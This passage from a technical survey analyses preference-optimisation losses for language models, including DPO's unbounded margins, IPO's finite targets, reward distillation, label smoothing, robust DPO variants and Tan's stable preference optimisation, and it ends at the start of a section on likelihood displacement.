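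Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove the corresponding statement for a whole dataset. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the model has a separate parameter for each response. Every global minimum of the DPO loss then has an infinite margin on every pair, for any positive β. They note that changing β can slow the approach to this solution but cannot change the solution itself.

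The first assumption fits most preference datasets, but language models don't have separate parameters for each response. Fisch and colleagues reply that such a model can have billions of parameters, far more than there are pairs, and that each pair usually has only one or a few labels.

Tang and colleagues are less worried. They point out that real preferences are almost never deterministic, so losses such as the logistic behave reasonably well in practice. But the model trains on labels, not on the underlying preferences, so their point holds only to the extent that the model treats similar pairs alike. Suppose 100 pairs are so similar that the model gives them all the same margin, and 80 of the labels favour the more detailed response. The logistic loss is then lowest when the scaled margin for that response is 1.39, just as if 100 people had rated one pair and 80 had preferred that response.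 If the model can tell the pairs apart, it can lower the loss further by fitting all 100 labels, including the 20 that favour the less detailed response.

A large model probably learns the shared pattern first and memorises individual labels later. How far the margin grows towards infinity then depends on how long training lasts.

### How fast the margin grows

A single pair is enough to show the speed. Under plain gradient descent with small steps, the scaled margin rises at a rate proportional to the size of the slope:

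$$\frac{du}{dt} = c\,\sigma(-u) = \frac{c}{1 + e^{u}}$$

Here $t$ is training time. The factor $c$ is the learning rate times $\beta^2$ times the squared length of the margin's gradient with respect to the weights. If $c$ stays constant and training starts at $u = 0$, the solution is

$$u + e^{u} = 1 + ct$$

For large $t$ the exponential dominates the left-hand side, so $u$ is close to $\log(ct)$.

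| Training time $ct$ | Scaled margin $u$ | Margin at β = 0.1 (nats) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 21.8 | 0.107 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 45.7 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 69.0 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 92.1 | 0.0001 |

Each tenfold increase in training time adds about $\log 10$, or 2.3, to the scaled margin. At β = 0.1, this adds 23 nats to the unscaled margin, which multiplies the ratio between the two responses' probabilities by ten billion. At β = 0.5, it adds 4.6 nats, a factor of 100. A larger β therefore slows the growth of the margin but sets no upper limit on it.

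This growth is hard to see in the loss. Between the second and third rows, the loss falls from 0.010 to 0.001, which would hardly show on a training curve, while the margin grows by as much as it did when the loss fell from 0.107 to 0.010.

The exponential and sigmoid losses give the same rate, because their slopes also shrink like $e^{-u}$ for large margins. With the Savage loss, $u$ grows more slowly because the slope shrinks like $e^{-2u}$, so ten times more training adds only about 1.15 to $u$.

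*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that a linear model's margins on all training examples go to infinity if some setting of the weights classifies every example correctly, the loss is logistic or exponential, and the learning rate is small enough. The weights grow like $\log t$ and the loss falls like $1/t$, where $t$ is training time. The margins of the examples that are hardest to separate grow by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in training time, and those of easier examples grow proportionally more. The loss on held-out data can rise in the meantime, because the growing weights also enlarge the margins by which the model gets some examples wrong.

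Language models aren't linear, and developers usually train them with Adam or a similar optimiser rather than plain gradient descent. Soudry and colleagues warn that Adam can change the direction in which the weights grow. It can also change the speed, because it divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size. This partly offsets the weakening slope, so the margin may grow faster than logarithmically.

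### Early stopping and the separate reward model

Stopping training early limits the margin, because the margin is finite at any finite time. Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as an extra form of regularisation, meaning any measure that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. The stopping time need not be exact, because the margin grows logarithmically. Once the margin is large, training twice as long as intended adds only about 0.7 to the scaled margin, or about 7 nats to the unscaled margin at β = 0.1. The learning rate enters the formula in the same way as training time, so multiplying it by ten has the same effect as training ten times longer.

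Tang and colleagues saw this interplay in language models trained to summarise text. They trained with each loss at a range of β values for 20,000 steps, saved the model every 2,000 steps, and used an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. As training moved a model away from the reference, its win rate first rose and then fell. With the logistic loss, the results for different values of β formed a nearly continuous curve of win rate against KL divergence. Stopping at the right step can therefore produce a chosen divergence at a given β, although some values of β gave better results overall.

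Stopping training at the same time for every pair cannot recover the strength of each preference. Suppose the earlier pairs with 55% and 95% agreement each have a single label, which matches the majority. If both margins respond equally to changes in the weights, they follow the same curve and are equal when training stops, although the second should be much larger. The model can separate the two pairs only through what it learns from other, similar pairs.

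RLHF usually trains its reward model with the logistic loss on the same kind of labels, so the optimal difference in reward is again infinite for a pair with one label. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids this problem in practice because the reward model underfits, stopping well short of the optimum. Developers regularise reward models on purpose. For example, when Nishimori and colleagues trained their reward model to rank handwritten digits, they randomly switched off a fifth of its units and clipped every reward to between −20 and 20, so no two rewards could differ by more than 40.

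The second stage of RLHF then starts from finite rewards, so β works as intended. DPO has no separate reward model, so underfitting the reward means undertraining the language model.

The explanation is plausible, but Azar and colleagues didn't test it, since their experiments compare only DPO and IPO. It also depends on how developers train reward models, not on anything in the RLHF objective. A reward model that fitted every label closely would pass the same extreme rewards on to the second stage.

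Fisch and colleagues provide some indirect support. They trained a separate reward model and then trained the language model to match the differences in reward between responses. The method performed about as well as earlier direct methods on unbiased preference data, and better than DPO and IPO on biased data. The gains were largest when they used several reward models and guarded against the worst case among them, so underfitting alone can't account for the results.

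### What an unlimited margin does to probabilities

An infinite margin sounds like extreme confidence in the preferred response. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) describes the danger in this way, warning that the model will "become overconfident and overfit to the winning response". But a probability can't exceed one, so the log-ratio of the preferred response has a ceiling:

$$a_w = \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) \;\le\; -\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$$

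The log-ratio of the rejected response has no floor, because a probability can get arbitrarily close to zero. The margin is $a_w - a_l$, so any part of it above the ceiling on $a_w$ must come from a fall in $a_l$. At an infinite margin, the rejected response has a probability of zero, but the preferred response can still have a probability below one.

Azar and colleagues' simplest example has two possible responses, each with a reference probability of 0.5. The log-probability of the preferred response can therefore rise at most $-\log 0.5 = \log 2$, about 0.69 nats, above its reference value. Because the reference is uniform, the margin $\rho$ equals $\log(\pi(y_w)/\pi(y_l))$, and the preferred response has probability $\sigma(\rho)$.

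| Margin $\rho$ | Probability of $y_w$ | $a_w$ | $a_l$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.380 | −0.620 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.686 | −4.314 |
| 23 | 0.9999999999 | 0.693 | −22.307 |

At a margin of 5 nats, the log-probability of the preferred response can rise by less than 0.01 nats. Almost all further growth in the margin comes from the rejected response becoming less likely. The preferred response approaches certainty in this example only because there is no third response that could gain probability.

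The claim that β has no effect applies to the end point of training, and β still matters when training is finite. Suppose a run stops at a scaled margin of 4.6. At β = 10, the margin is 0.46 nats and the preferred response has a probability of 0.61, fairly close to the reference. At β = 0.1, the margin is 46 nats and the rejected response has a probability near zero.

Real responses have log-probabilities far below the maximum of zero. For example, a preferred response of 200 tokens might have a reference log-probability of −150 nats, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.47. Its log-ratio can then rise as high as 150. If its log-probability rises by 10 nats, the response becomes 22,000 times as probable, and the typical token probability rises from 0.47 to 0.50. The probability of the whole response is still only about $10^{-61}$, so a user who sampled from the model would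 almost certainly never see that exact text.

In this case, the upper limit on the preferred response's probability doesn't force the rejected response's probability down. At β = 0.1, training ten times as long adds about 23 nats to the margin, and the preferred response's log-probability could rise by six times that amount before its probability reached one.

However, the rejected response can supply very little of the probability needed for such a gain. Suppose it also starts at −150 nats. If training transferred all its probability to the preferred response, the preferred response would only double in probability, a gain of $\log 2$. The limit from the two-response example therefore applies here to what one response can gain from the other. To gain 10 nats, the preferred response needs about 22,000 times the rejected response's starting probability, and nearly all of that must come from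 responses outside the pair.

A margin loss does not require such a transfer, because it depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Fisch and colleagues show that, in their setting, even a model that gives the preferred responses almost no probability can come arbitrarily close to the minimum of the DPO loss.

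## Giving the margin a finite target, with equal or unequal penalties

IPO trains every pair towards the same finite margin and penalises an overshoot as heavily as an equal shortfall. Azar and colleagues derived its squared loss from a version of the RLHF objective in which rewards cannot be infinite. Several other losses have a finite target but penalise an overshoot more lightly or not at all.

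### A reward between 0 and 1

The derivation starts from a general objective, written here for a single prompt:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\left[\Psi\big(p^*(y \succ y')\big)\right] - \tau \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset, $\tau$ is a positive constant that corresponds to β, and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function. If $\Psi(q)$ is the log-odds, $\log(q/(1-q))$, and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the expression in the first term is the reward of $y$ minus a constant. The objective is then the RLHF objective, which has the same optimum as DPO. The log-odds are infinite at $q = 1$, so a preference with probability 1 gives an infinite margin.

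Any bounded $\Psi$ avoids this. Azar and colleagues took the simplest one, the identity $\Psi(q) = q$, which gave the method its name. The reward of a response is then its win rate,

$$g(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}\left[p^*(y \succ y')\right]$$

or the probability that a random person prefers it to a random response from $\mu$. The optimal model has the same form as before, with $g$ in place of $r$, so the optimal margin between two responses is

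$$\rho^*(y, y') = \frac{g(y) - g(y')}{\tau}$$

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so no margin can exceed $1/\tau$, which is 10 nats at $\tau = 0.1$. Each percentage point of win rate adds the same amount to the margin, whether the increase is from 50% to 51% or from 98% to 99%.

A win rate exists for any pattern of preferences, including circular ones, so IPO doesn't need the Bradley–Terry assumption. But a response's win rate depends on its competitors. Adding weak responses to the pool raises the win rate of every good response, even if nobody's opinion of the good ones has changed.

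### From the objective to the squared loss

A loss that is zero at this optimum is easy to write down:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \mu}\left[\left(\rho(y, y') - \frac{g(y) - g(y')}{\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

Azar and colleagues prove that the loss has no other local or global minimum if $\mu$ and the reference model cover the same responses. But the win rates are unknown, because a dataset contains only labels, $I(y, y')$, which equal 1 if the rater preferred $y$ and 0 otherwise.

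Their solution is to replace $g(y) - g(y')$ with the label. For a single pair this looks wrong, because the label's average is $p^*(y \succ y')$ and not a difference of win rates. Averaged over all pairs, however, the two losses differ only by a constant. Write $a(y)$ for the log-ratio of $y$, so that $\rho = a(y) - a(y')$. When we expand the squares, the only part that involves both the model and the label is

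$$\mathbb{E}[\rho\, I] = \mathbb{E}[a(y)\, g(y)] - \mathbb{E}[a(y')\,(1 - g(y'))] = \mathbb{E}[(2g(y) - 1)\, a(y)]$$

Replacing $I$ with $g(y) - g(y')$ gives the same result because the average win rate is one half. This step requires $y$ and $y'$ to be independent draws from the same distribution.

Each labelled pair then enters the loss twice, once in each order. With the preferred response first, the label is 1 and the margin is $\rho$. With the rejected response first, the label is 0 and the margin is $-\rho$. The average of the two terms is

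$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\left(\rho - \tfrac{1}{\tau}\right)^2 + \rho^2\right] = \left(\rho - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{4\tau^2}$$

The last term doesn't depend on the model, so the IPO loss is the squared distance between the margin and a target of $1/(2\tau)$. Apart from a constant factor, it is the loss $(u - 1)^2$ from the earlier tables with $\beta = 2\tau$.

The target is half the maximum of $1/\tau$ because, with only two responses, the win rates differ by 1/2. Suppose everyone prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ and $\mu$ produces each half the time. Half of $y_1$'s comparisons are with $y_2$, which it wins, and half are with itself, which count as ties, so its win rate is 3/4 and that of $y_2$ is 1/4. With a uniform reference, the probability of $y_1$ at the optimum is $\sigma(1/(2\tau))$, which is 0.993 at $\tau = 0.1$, 0.622 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.512 at $\tau = 10$. So $\tau$ controls the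 distance from the reference model even though the preference is certain.

### Three responses with conflicting targets

With three responses, the targets can conflict. In the dataset described earlier, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, once each, and the reference is uniform. Under DPO the three labels are compatible, because raising A and lowering C never narrows a margin. A's probability therefore goes to one for every $\tau$.

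IPO has the same target $T = 1/(2\tau)$ for all three margins, and no model can meet all of them. If A is $T$ above B and B is $T$ above C, then A is $2T$ above C. Let $m_1$ be the margin between A and B, and $m_2$ the margin between B and C. The loss is proportional to

$$(m_1 - T)^2 + (m_2 - T)^2 + (m_1 + m_2 - T)^2$$

Setting the derivatives with respect to $m_1$ and $m_2$ to zero gives $2m_1 + m_2 = 2T$ and $m_1 + 2m_2 = 2T$. The solution is $m_1 = m_2 = \tfrac{2}{3}T$, so the margin between A and C is $\tfrac{4}{3}T$.

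| $\tau$ | Target $T$ | A–B and B–C | A–C | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 0.964 | 0.034 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.448 | 0.321 | 0.230 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.344 | 0.333 | 0.322 |

The loss pulls the A–C margin back towards the target. At the optimum, this margin is a third above the target and the other two are a third below it. The comparison with B pushes A up, the comparison with C pushes it down, and the two effects cancel.

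This compromise is also the optimum of the original objective. With three equally likely responses, the win rates are 5/6 for A, 1/2 for B and 1/6 for C. Adjacent responses differ by 1/3, so their optimal margin is $1/(3\tau)$, or two thirds of $T$. The least-squares fit therefore recovers differences in win rate from labels that record only wins and losses.

Azar and colleagues also tried four responses with less orderly preferences. The first response beats the second 99% of the time but loses to each of the others 75% of the time, and the fourth beats every other response 75% of the time. At $\tau = 0.1$, IPO favoured the fourth response and DPO the first. They attribute DPO's choice to the 99% figure, but the logistic loss can't fully explain it. If every pair is equally common in the data, each response's predicted wins at the optimum add up to its actual wins, so the logistic loss also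 ranks responses by win rate. The fourth response wins 75% of its comparisons and the first only 50%. DPO's preference for the first response may instead come from how they sampled the pairs or how long they trained.

### The cost of pulling margins back

At $\tau = 0.1$, the target is 5 nats, and a pair with a margin of 15 nats has the same loss as a pair whose margin the model has moved in the wrong direction, to −5 nats.

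Wide margins can arise for good reasons. If a rejected response is in the wrong language or breaks off mid-sentence, a model that has learned from other pairs to avoid such text may make it far less likely than the target requires. IPO then raises the log-probability of the rejected response and lowers that of the preferred one until the margin returns to 5. This is most likely to happen with the pairs that are easiest to separate, and it takes up training effort that could go to harder pairs.

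Fisch and colleagues raise a related objection, that adding consistent comparisons can shrink a margin. If the data contain only "A beats B" and "B beats C", IPO can meet both targets exactly, which puts A and C $2T$ apart. Adding "A beats C" should make A's superiority over C more certain, but it shrinks their margin to $\tfrac{4}{3}T$. In a chain of $n$ responses, adding all the missing comparisons shrinks the margin between best and worst from $(n-1)T$ to $2\tfrac{n-1}{n}T$. For ten responses, the margin falls from $9T$ to $1.8T$.

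The arithmetic is right, but the larger margin is the anomaly. The IPO objective limits every margin to $1/\tau$, or $2T$, and $9T$ is more than four times that. The margin grows this large because the chain leaves out most pairs, whereas the derivation assumes that pairs are independent draws from $\mu$. IPO's squared loss therefore keeps margins within the intended range only for pairs in the data, or when the data cover most combinations. In ordinary preference data each response appears in a single pair, so the targets don't conflict in this way.

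The more practical problem is that every pair with a single label has the same target, however strongly raters would agree on it.

### A separate target for each pair

The reward-matching method of Fisch and colleagues gives each pair its own target. With $r$ as the score from a reward model trained on the preference data, the loss is

$$\left(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) - \beta\rho\right)^2$$

which is lowest at a margin of $(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))/\beta$. They call this reward distillation. At $\beta = 0.1$, a pair with a reward difference of 0.2 has a target of 2 nats and a pair with a difference of 3 has a target of 30. The penalty is still equal on both sides, but a pair that is easy to separate can have a wide margin without overshooting.

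This is the margin that the RLHF objective requires. Fisch and colleagues prove that a model that minimises the loss also maximises the RLHF objective for the same reward, as long as the rewards are finite and the training pairs cover every possible response. IPO is the special case in which the preferred response always has a reward of 1 and the rejected response a reward of 0.

The extra computation is moderate, because developers can score all the responses once, before training. The reward model can also be larger than the language model. The pairs don't need preference labels, since swapping the two responses doesn't change the loss. One weakness is that a mistake by the reward model becomes a target, and the symmetric penalty pushes the language model towards it from either side.

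The gains on biased data came from an experiment with summaries of Reddit posts and small PaLM 2 models. The researchers trained one reward model as an "oracle", relabelled all the pairs with it, and then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. The oracle preferred the longer summary in 61% of cases where the lengths clearly differed. A method that learned a false rule about length would therefore score badly when the oracle judged its summaries.

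When the longer summary was preferred half the time or less, every version with distillation beat both DPO and IPO. The best version generally used an ensemble of five reward models, trained on subsets with different length biases. For each batch of pairs, its loss used the reward model that best matched the language model's current margins, and added a penalty for diverging from the reference model. When the longer summary was preferred more than 60% of the time, a single reward model did best.

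The design somewhat favours distillation, because the labels came from a reward model and distillation works by fitting one. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, which Fisch and colleagues did not bias, the advantage nearly disappeared. With Gemini 1.0 Ultra as judge, the ensemble beat DPO in 49.7% of comparisons and lost in 46.9%, while the single reward model won 48.2% and lost 48.2%. Per-pair targets therefore seem most useful when the preference data contain a known bias that one or more reward models can help to correct.

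Some papers use the term "target margin" differently. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) adjusts an offset $\gamma$ for each pair inside the logistic loss, giving $-\log\sigma(u - \gamma)$. The offset shifts the curve to the right, so the push has half its maximum strength at $u = \gamma$ instead of at zero. The loss still falls as $u$ grows past $\gamma$, so training does not stop there.

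Yang and colleagues describe DPO as a smooth version of the hinge loss on the raw log-probability margin, with the reference model's margin (its log-probability for the preferred response minus that for the rejected one) as the target. Relative to the reference model, this target is $\rho = 0$, where training begins, and the logistic loss pushes every pair past it.

### Losses that stop at a threshold

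The hinge and truncated quadratic losses are flat above $u = 1$, so neither penalises the model for pushing an easily separated pair past that point.

This changes the result for A, B and C. All three losses are zero once A is at least $1/\beta$ above B and B is at least $1/\beta$ above C, so the targets no longer conflict. With $\beta = 1$ and small gradient steps from the uniform reference, training brings both neighbouring margins to 1 and the margin between A and C to 2. A's probability is then 0.67, compared with 0.56 under the squared loss with the same target. Removing the comparison between A and C wouldn't change the result, so Fisch and colleagues' objection doesn't apply to these losses.

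Once a margin reaches the threshold, the loss does nothing to stop training on other pairs from widening it further. Infinitely many models have zero loss, and some of them are very far from the reference. The model that training reaches depends on the starting point and the optimiser.

This weakness hardly showed in Tang and colleagues' summarisation experiments. At large values of β, the truncated quadratic and squared losses both kept the model closer to the reference than the other losses did. The hinge loss came next, followed by the logistic, exponential and Savage losses. The truncated quadratic and squared losses are identical up to $u = 1$ and differ only in the squared loss's pull-back beyond it, so the pull-back seems to have added little in these experiments. The model may have stayed close to the reference mainly because both losses push less as the margin nears the target.

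### Label smoothing

Label smoothing gives the logistic loss a finite target by treating every label as slightly uncertain. Instead of assuming that $y_w$ is better with probability 1, the loss assumes a probability of $1 - \varepsilon$:

$$f_\varepsilon(u) = -(1 - \varepsilon)\log\sigma(u) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-u)$$

*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) credits this version of DPO to Mitchell (2023), who called it conservative DPO. The smoothing rate $\varepsilon$ lies between 0 and ½. Since $-\log\sigma(-u) = u - \log\sigma(u)$, the formula simplifies to

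$$f_\varepsilon(u) = \log(1 + e^{-u}) + \varepsilon u, \qquad f_\varepsilon'(u) = \sigma(u) - (1 - \varepsilon)$$

Smoothing thus adds a gentle upward slope to the logistic curve. The total slope is zero where $\sigma(u) = 1 - \varepsilon$, so the target is

$$u = \log\frac{1 - \varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

| $\varepsilon$ | Target $u$ | Target margin at β = 0.1 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 46.0 |
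| 0.05 | 2.94 | 29.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 22.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 13.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 4.1 |

Far below the target the slope approaches $-(1 - \varepsilon)$, and far above it the slope approaches $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the upward push on the margin of a badly ranked pair is therefore up to nine times as strong as the downward pull on a very wide margin. This pull doesn't fade as the margin grows, so the loss keeps pulling extreme margins back towards the target.

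The smoothing rate can vary from pair to pair. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) writes the loss with a soft label $\hat{p}$ for each pair, an estimate of the probability that $y_w$ is better. The target is then $\log(\hat{p}/(1 - \hat{p}))$, the optimum that plain DPO would have if many raters had judged the pair and a share $\hat{p}$ had preferred $y_w$. This also gives per-pair targets, but from estimated probabilities instead of rewards. Averaging IPO's squared loss over both labels in the same way moves its target to $(2\hat{p} - 1)/(2\tau)$.

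### Smoothing and wrong labels

Label smoothing adds to the effect of wrong labels instead of correcting it, though developers often justify smoothing by the presence of such labels and set $\varepsilon$ to the estimated error rate. Reversed labels already add a term $\varepsilon u$ to the expected logistic loss, as shown earlier, and smoothing adds another. Suppose the true labels for a group of similar pairs all favour the same kind of response, but 10% of them have been reversed. The expected logistic loss for this group is lowest at $u = 2.20$. Smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ raises the effective error rate to 18% and lowers the optimum to 1.52.

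Smoothing also only slightly reduces the influence of a mislabelled pair that the model confidently ranks against its label. At $u = -4$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the slope is −0.88, compared with −0.98 for plain DPO. *ROPO* (2024) identifies this part of the curve as the problem, since DPO gives the most weight to pairs whose labels disagree most with the model. It weights those pairs more conservatively.

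*Provably Robust DPO* shows that the smoothed loss is an upper bound on the loss one gets by modelling random label reversals exactly. The exact version is

$$-\log\big((1 - \varepsilon)\,\sigma(u) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-u)\big)$$

This curve models the noise exactly, and it keeps falling towards $-\log(1 - \varepsilon)$ as the margin grows, so it has no finite target. The finite target in conservative DPO therefore comes from the approximation.

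Another correction for the same noise has the opposite effect on the margin. Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm*, give the "robust DPO" loss of Chowdhury and colleagues, which subtracts the reversed term where smoothing adds it. For the logistic loss $f$, it is

$$\frac{(1 - \varepsilon) f(u) - \varepsilon f(-u)}{1 - 2\varepsilon} = f(u) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1 - 2\varepsilon}\,u$$

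The robust DPO loss has the same expected value on noisy labels as the ordinary DPO loss has on clean ones, so it removes the bias that smoothing increases. But the extra term now slopes downwards, and the loss falls without limit as the margin grows. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the slope stays below −0.125 however large the margin gets. At $u = 4$ it is −0.143, about eight times the slope of plain DPO. On a pair with a single label, robust DPO therefore pushes the margin up faster than DPO does.

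*DARC* (2026) also uses the name "robust DPO", but for a different loss that takes the worst case over a range of possible label probabilities. When the margin is positive, the worst case is the lowest probability in the range. If the range is 0.8 to 1, the loss for positive margins is the smoothed loss with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, which has a finite target of 1.39. Anyone who uses robust DPO should check the formula, because this version bounds the margin while the other makes it grow faster.

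Wrong labels still do damage when the margin has a finite target. Im and Li's *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* analyses training that stops after a finite number of steps, for IPO and SLiC as well as DPO, and describes how performance on new data declines as label noise rises.

### A steep side and a shallow side

Tan (2025), in *A Principled Loss Function for Direct Language Model Alignment*, combines a fixed target with a very uneven penalty. The main part of the loss is

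$$f(u) = -u e^{-u}, \qquad f'(u) = (u - 1)e^{-u}$$

which is lowest at $u = 1$, with a value of $-1/e$, about −0.368. Tan calls the method stable preference optimisation.

Tan argues for a finite target because the optimal margin under RLHF is the difference in reward divided by β, whereas DPO pushes the margin towards infinity. DPO does this only for pairs whose labels all agree. Tan's method also departs from the RLHF optimum. The reward differences are unknown, so Tan absorbs them into β, which gives every pair the same target of $1/\beta$, as in IPO. Reward distillation is closer to the optimum because it estimates the differences.

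Tan's loss differs from IPO in how much it penalises missing the target. The following table gives the increase in loss above its minimum for a scaled margin one or two units away from the target.

| Loss | 2 below | 1 below | 1 above | 2 above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Truncated quadratic | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Smoothed logistic, ε = 0.1 | 0.294 | 0.059 | 0.035 | 0.110 |
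| Tan | 3.086 | 0.368 | 0.097 | 0.219 |

The target for the hinge and truncated quadratic losses is the threshold at $u = 1$. Tan's loss penalises a shortfall of one unit 3.8 times as heavily as an equal overshoot, and a shortfall of two units 14 times as heavily. The smoothed logistic loss is much closer to symmetric, with ratios of 1.7 and 2.7.

For large margins, the loss rises towards zero from below, although Tan describes it as decaying to zero. The loss at an infinite margin is therefore 0.368 higher than at the target, and the same as at a margin of zero, where training starts. The pull back towards the target is strongest at $u = 2$, where the slope is 0.135, and weakens as the slope falls to 0.055 at $u = 4$ and 0.002 at $u = 8$. A pair that has overshot a little therefore gets a moderate correction, while one that has overshot a lot gets almost none.

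On the other side, this loss is steeper than any in the earlier tables. At $u = -4$ the slope is −273, five times that of the exponential loss and nearly 280 times that of the logistic. A few mislabelled pairs that the model confidently ranks the other way could dominate a batch's gradient. Tan doesn't discuss this risk.

### A target for the rejected response

Even when every margin is on target, the responses' probabilities can vary widely. In an appendix, Azar and colleagues give an example in which the reference model covers three responses but the data compare only two. IPO then fixes the ratio between those two and leaves the third response's probability unconstrained. With a uniform reference and a margin of 5 nats, the preferred and rejected responses could have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.006. They could also have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.00007, with nearly all the probability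 on the third response, and the loss would be the same.

Tan adds a term that addresses this. It applies the same curve to the rejected response alone, with a second constant $\alpha$:

$$-v e^{-v}, \qquad v = \alpha \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} = -\alpha\, a_l$$

This is an anchor term, because it depends on the probability of one response and not just on the margin. It is lowest at $v = 1$, where the log-ratio of the rejected response is $-1/\alpha$. The main term is lowest at a margin of $1/\beta$. If training meets both targets, the preferred response ends at

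$$a_w = \frac{1}{\beta} + a_l = \frac{1}{\beta} - \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = \beta$, the preferred response ends up as likely as it was under the reference model, and the whole margin comes from making the rejected response less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, the rejected response's log-probability falls by 5 nats and the preferred one's rises by 5. If $\alpha$ is 0.05 instead, the rejected response's log-probability falls by 20 nats and the preferred one's falls by 10, which makes the preferred response about 22,000 times less likely than under the reference model. So if $\alpha$ is smaller than $\beta$, even a perfectly successful run lowers the preferred response's probability. Tan doesn't report the value of $\alpha$ or $\beta$.

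In the first steps, the main term pushes the preferred response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down with equal strength $\beta$, and the extra term pushes the rejected one's down further with strength $\alpha$. If $\alpha = \beta$, the loss initially pushes the rejected response down twice as hard as it pushes the preferred one up.

Like the main term, the extra term is steeper on one side. It penalises a rise in the rejected response's probability heavily but a fall beyond the target only lightly, so it gives limited protection if both responses start to lose probability together.

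### Whether the gradients vanish

Tan's main theoretical claim is about stability. In DPO, the derivative of the loss with respect to the rejected response's probability is

$$\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-u)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)}$$

Tan points out that as the rejected response becomes very unlikely, dividing by its probability can make this derivative extremely large. For the main term of the new loss, the derivative is

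$$-\frac{\beta\,(u - 1)\,e^{-u}}{\pi(y_l \mid x)}$$

Tan argues that the factor $e^{-u}$ shrinks much faster than $1/\pi(y_l \mid x)$ grows, so the derivative goes to zero.

We can check this by holding the preferred response's probability fixed. The scaled margin is then a constant minus $\beta \log \pi(y_l \mid x)$, and so

$$e^{-u} \propto \pi(y_l \mid x)^{\beta}, \qquad \frac{e^{-u}}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} \propto \pi(y_l \mid x)^{\beta - 1}$$

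When β is below one, the exponent $\beta - 1$ is negative, so the derivative grows without limit as the rejected response's probability falls. At $\beta = 0.1$, if the rejected response becomes ten billion times less likely, $e^{-u}$ shrinks by a factor of only 10, while $1/\pi(y_l \mid x)$ grows by a factor of ten billion. The claim holds only for β above one, where DPO's derivative vanishes too. For large margins, $\sigma(-u)$ is close to $e^{-u}$, so the two derivatives differ in size by a factor of $u - 1$, and Tan's is larger once the scaled margin exceeds about 2.

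But a diverging derivative need not make training unstable, because training adjusts the model's weights, not the probabilities. The derivatives with respect to log-probabilities matter more, and they shrink for both losses at any β. At $u = 8$ the slope is −0.0003 for DPO and 0.002 for Tan's loss. The gradient explosion that Tan attributes to DPO, and the cure for it, therefore concern a quantity that doesn't drive training directly. If the new loss is better, its finite target and the extra term on the rejected response are more likely reasons.

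### Tan's results

Tan fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ordinary conversations, then trained each on UltraFeedback, once with DPO and once with the new loss. With GPT-4 as the judge, the new loss beat DPO in 56.5% of comparisons for Qwen and 53.7% for Llama. Against the models before preference training, the new loss won 95.2% and 93.7% of comparisons, while DPO won 91.7% and 91.5%.

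The gains are modest, and the evidence for them is weak. Tan doesn't state how many prompts the comparisons used. With 500 prompts, the standard error would be about 2.2 percentage points, so the Llama result would be less than two standard errors from an even split. Tan also doesn't describe any search over β for DPO, and such a search could close a gap of this size. Tan reports no comparison with IPO, which has the same kind of target, and no run without the extra term, so we can't tell which part of the loss helps.

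Tan expects the loss to prevent "simultaneous sharp declines in the probabilities of both positive and negative examples". The preprint reports only win rates, not either response's likelihood, so it is unknown whether the preferred responses became more or less likely during training.

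## Why the preferred response can become less likely

No margin loss determines the probability of the preferred response, whatever the shape of its curve. The loss depends on the two log-ratios only through their difference, so adding the same amount $c$ to both leaves it unchanged:

$$f\big(\beta\,[(a_w + c) - (a_l + c)]\big) = f\big(\beta\,[a_w - a_l]\big)$$

Log-ratios of +3 for the preferred response and −2 for the rejected one give a margin of 5, and so do log-ratios of −20 and −25. In the first case, the preferred response is about 20 times as likely as under the reference model. In the second, it is about 500 million times less likely. Because the margins are equal, every margin loss has the same value in both cases. Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call this likelihood underdetermination in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*.

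In practice, both log-ratios often fall. Several research groups noticed in 2024 that preferred responses tend to lose probability during DPO training even as the margin grows. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. By their definition, it occurs when training reduces both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses.

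### Minimisers that avoid the preferred responses

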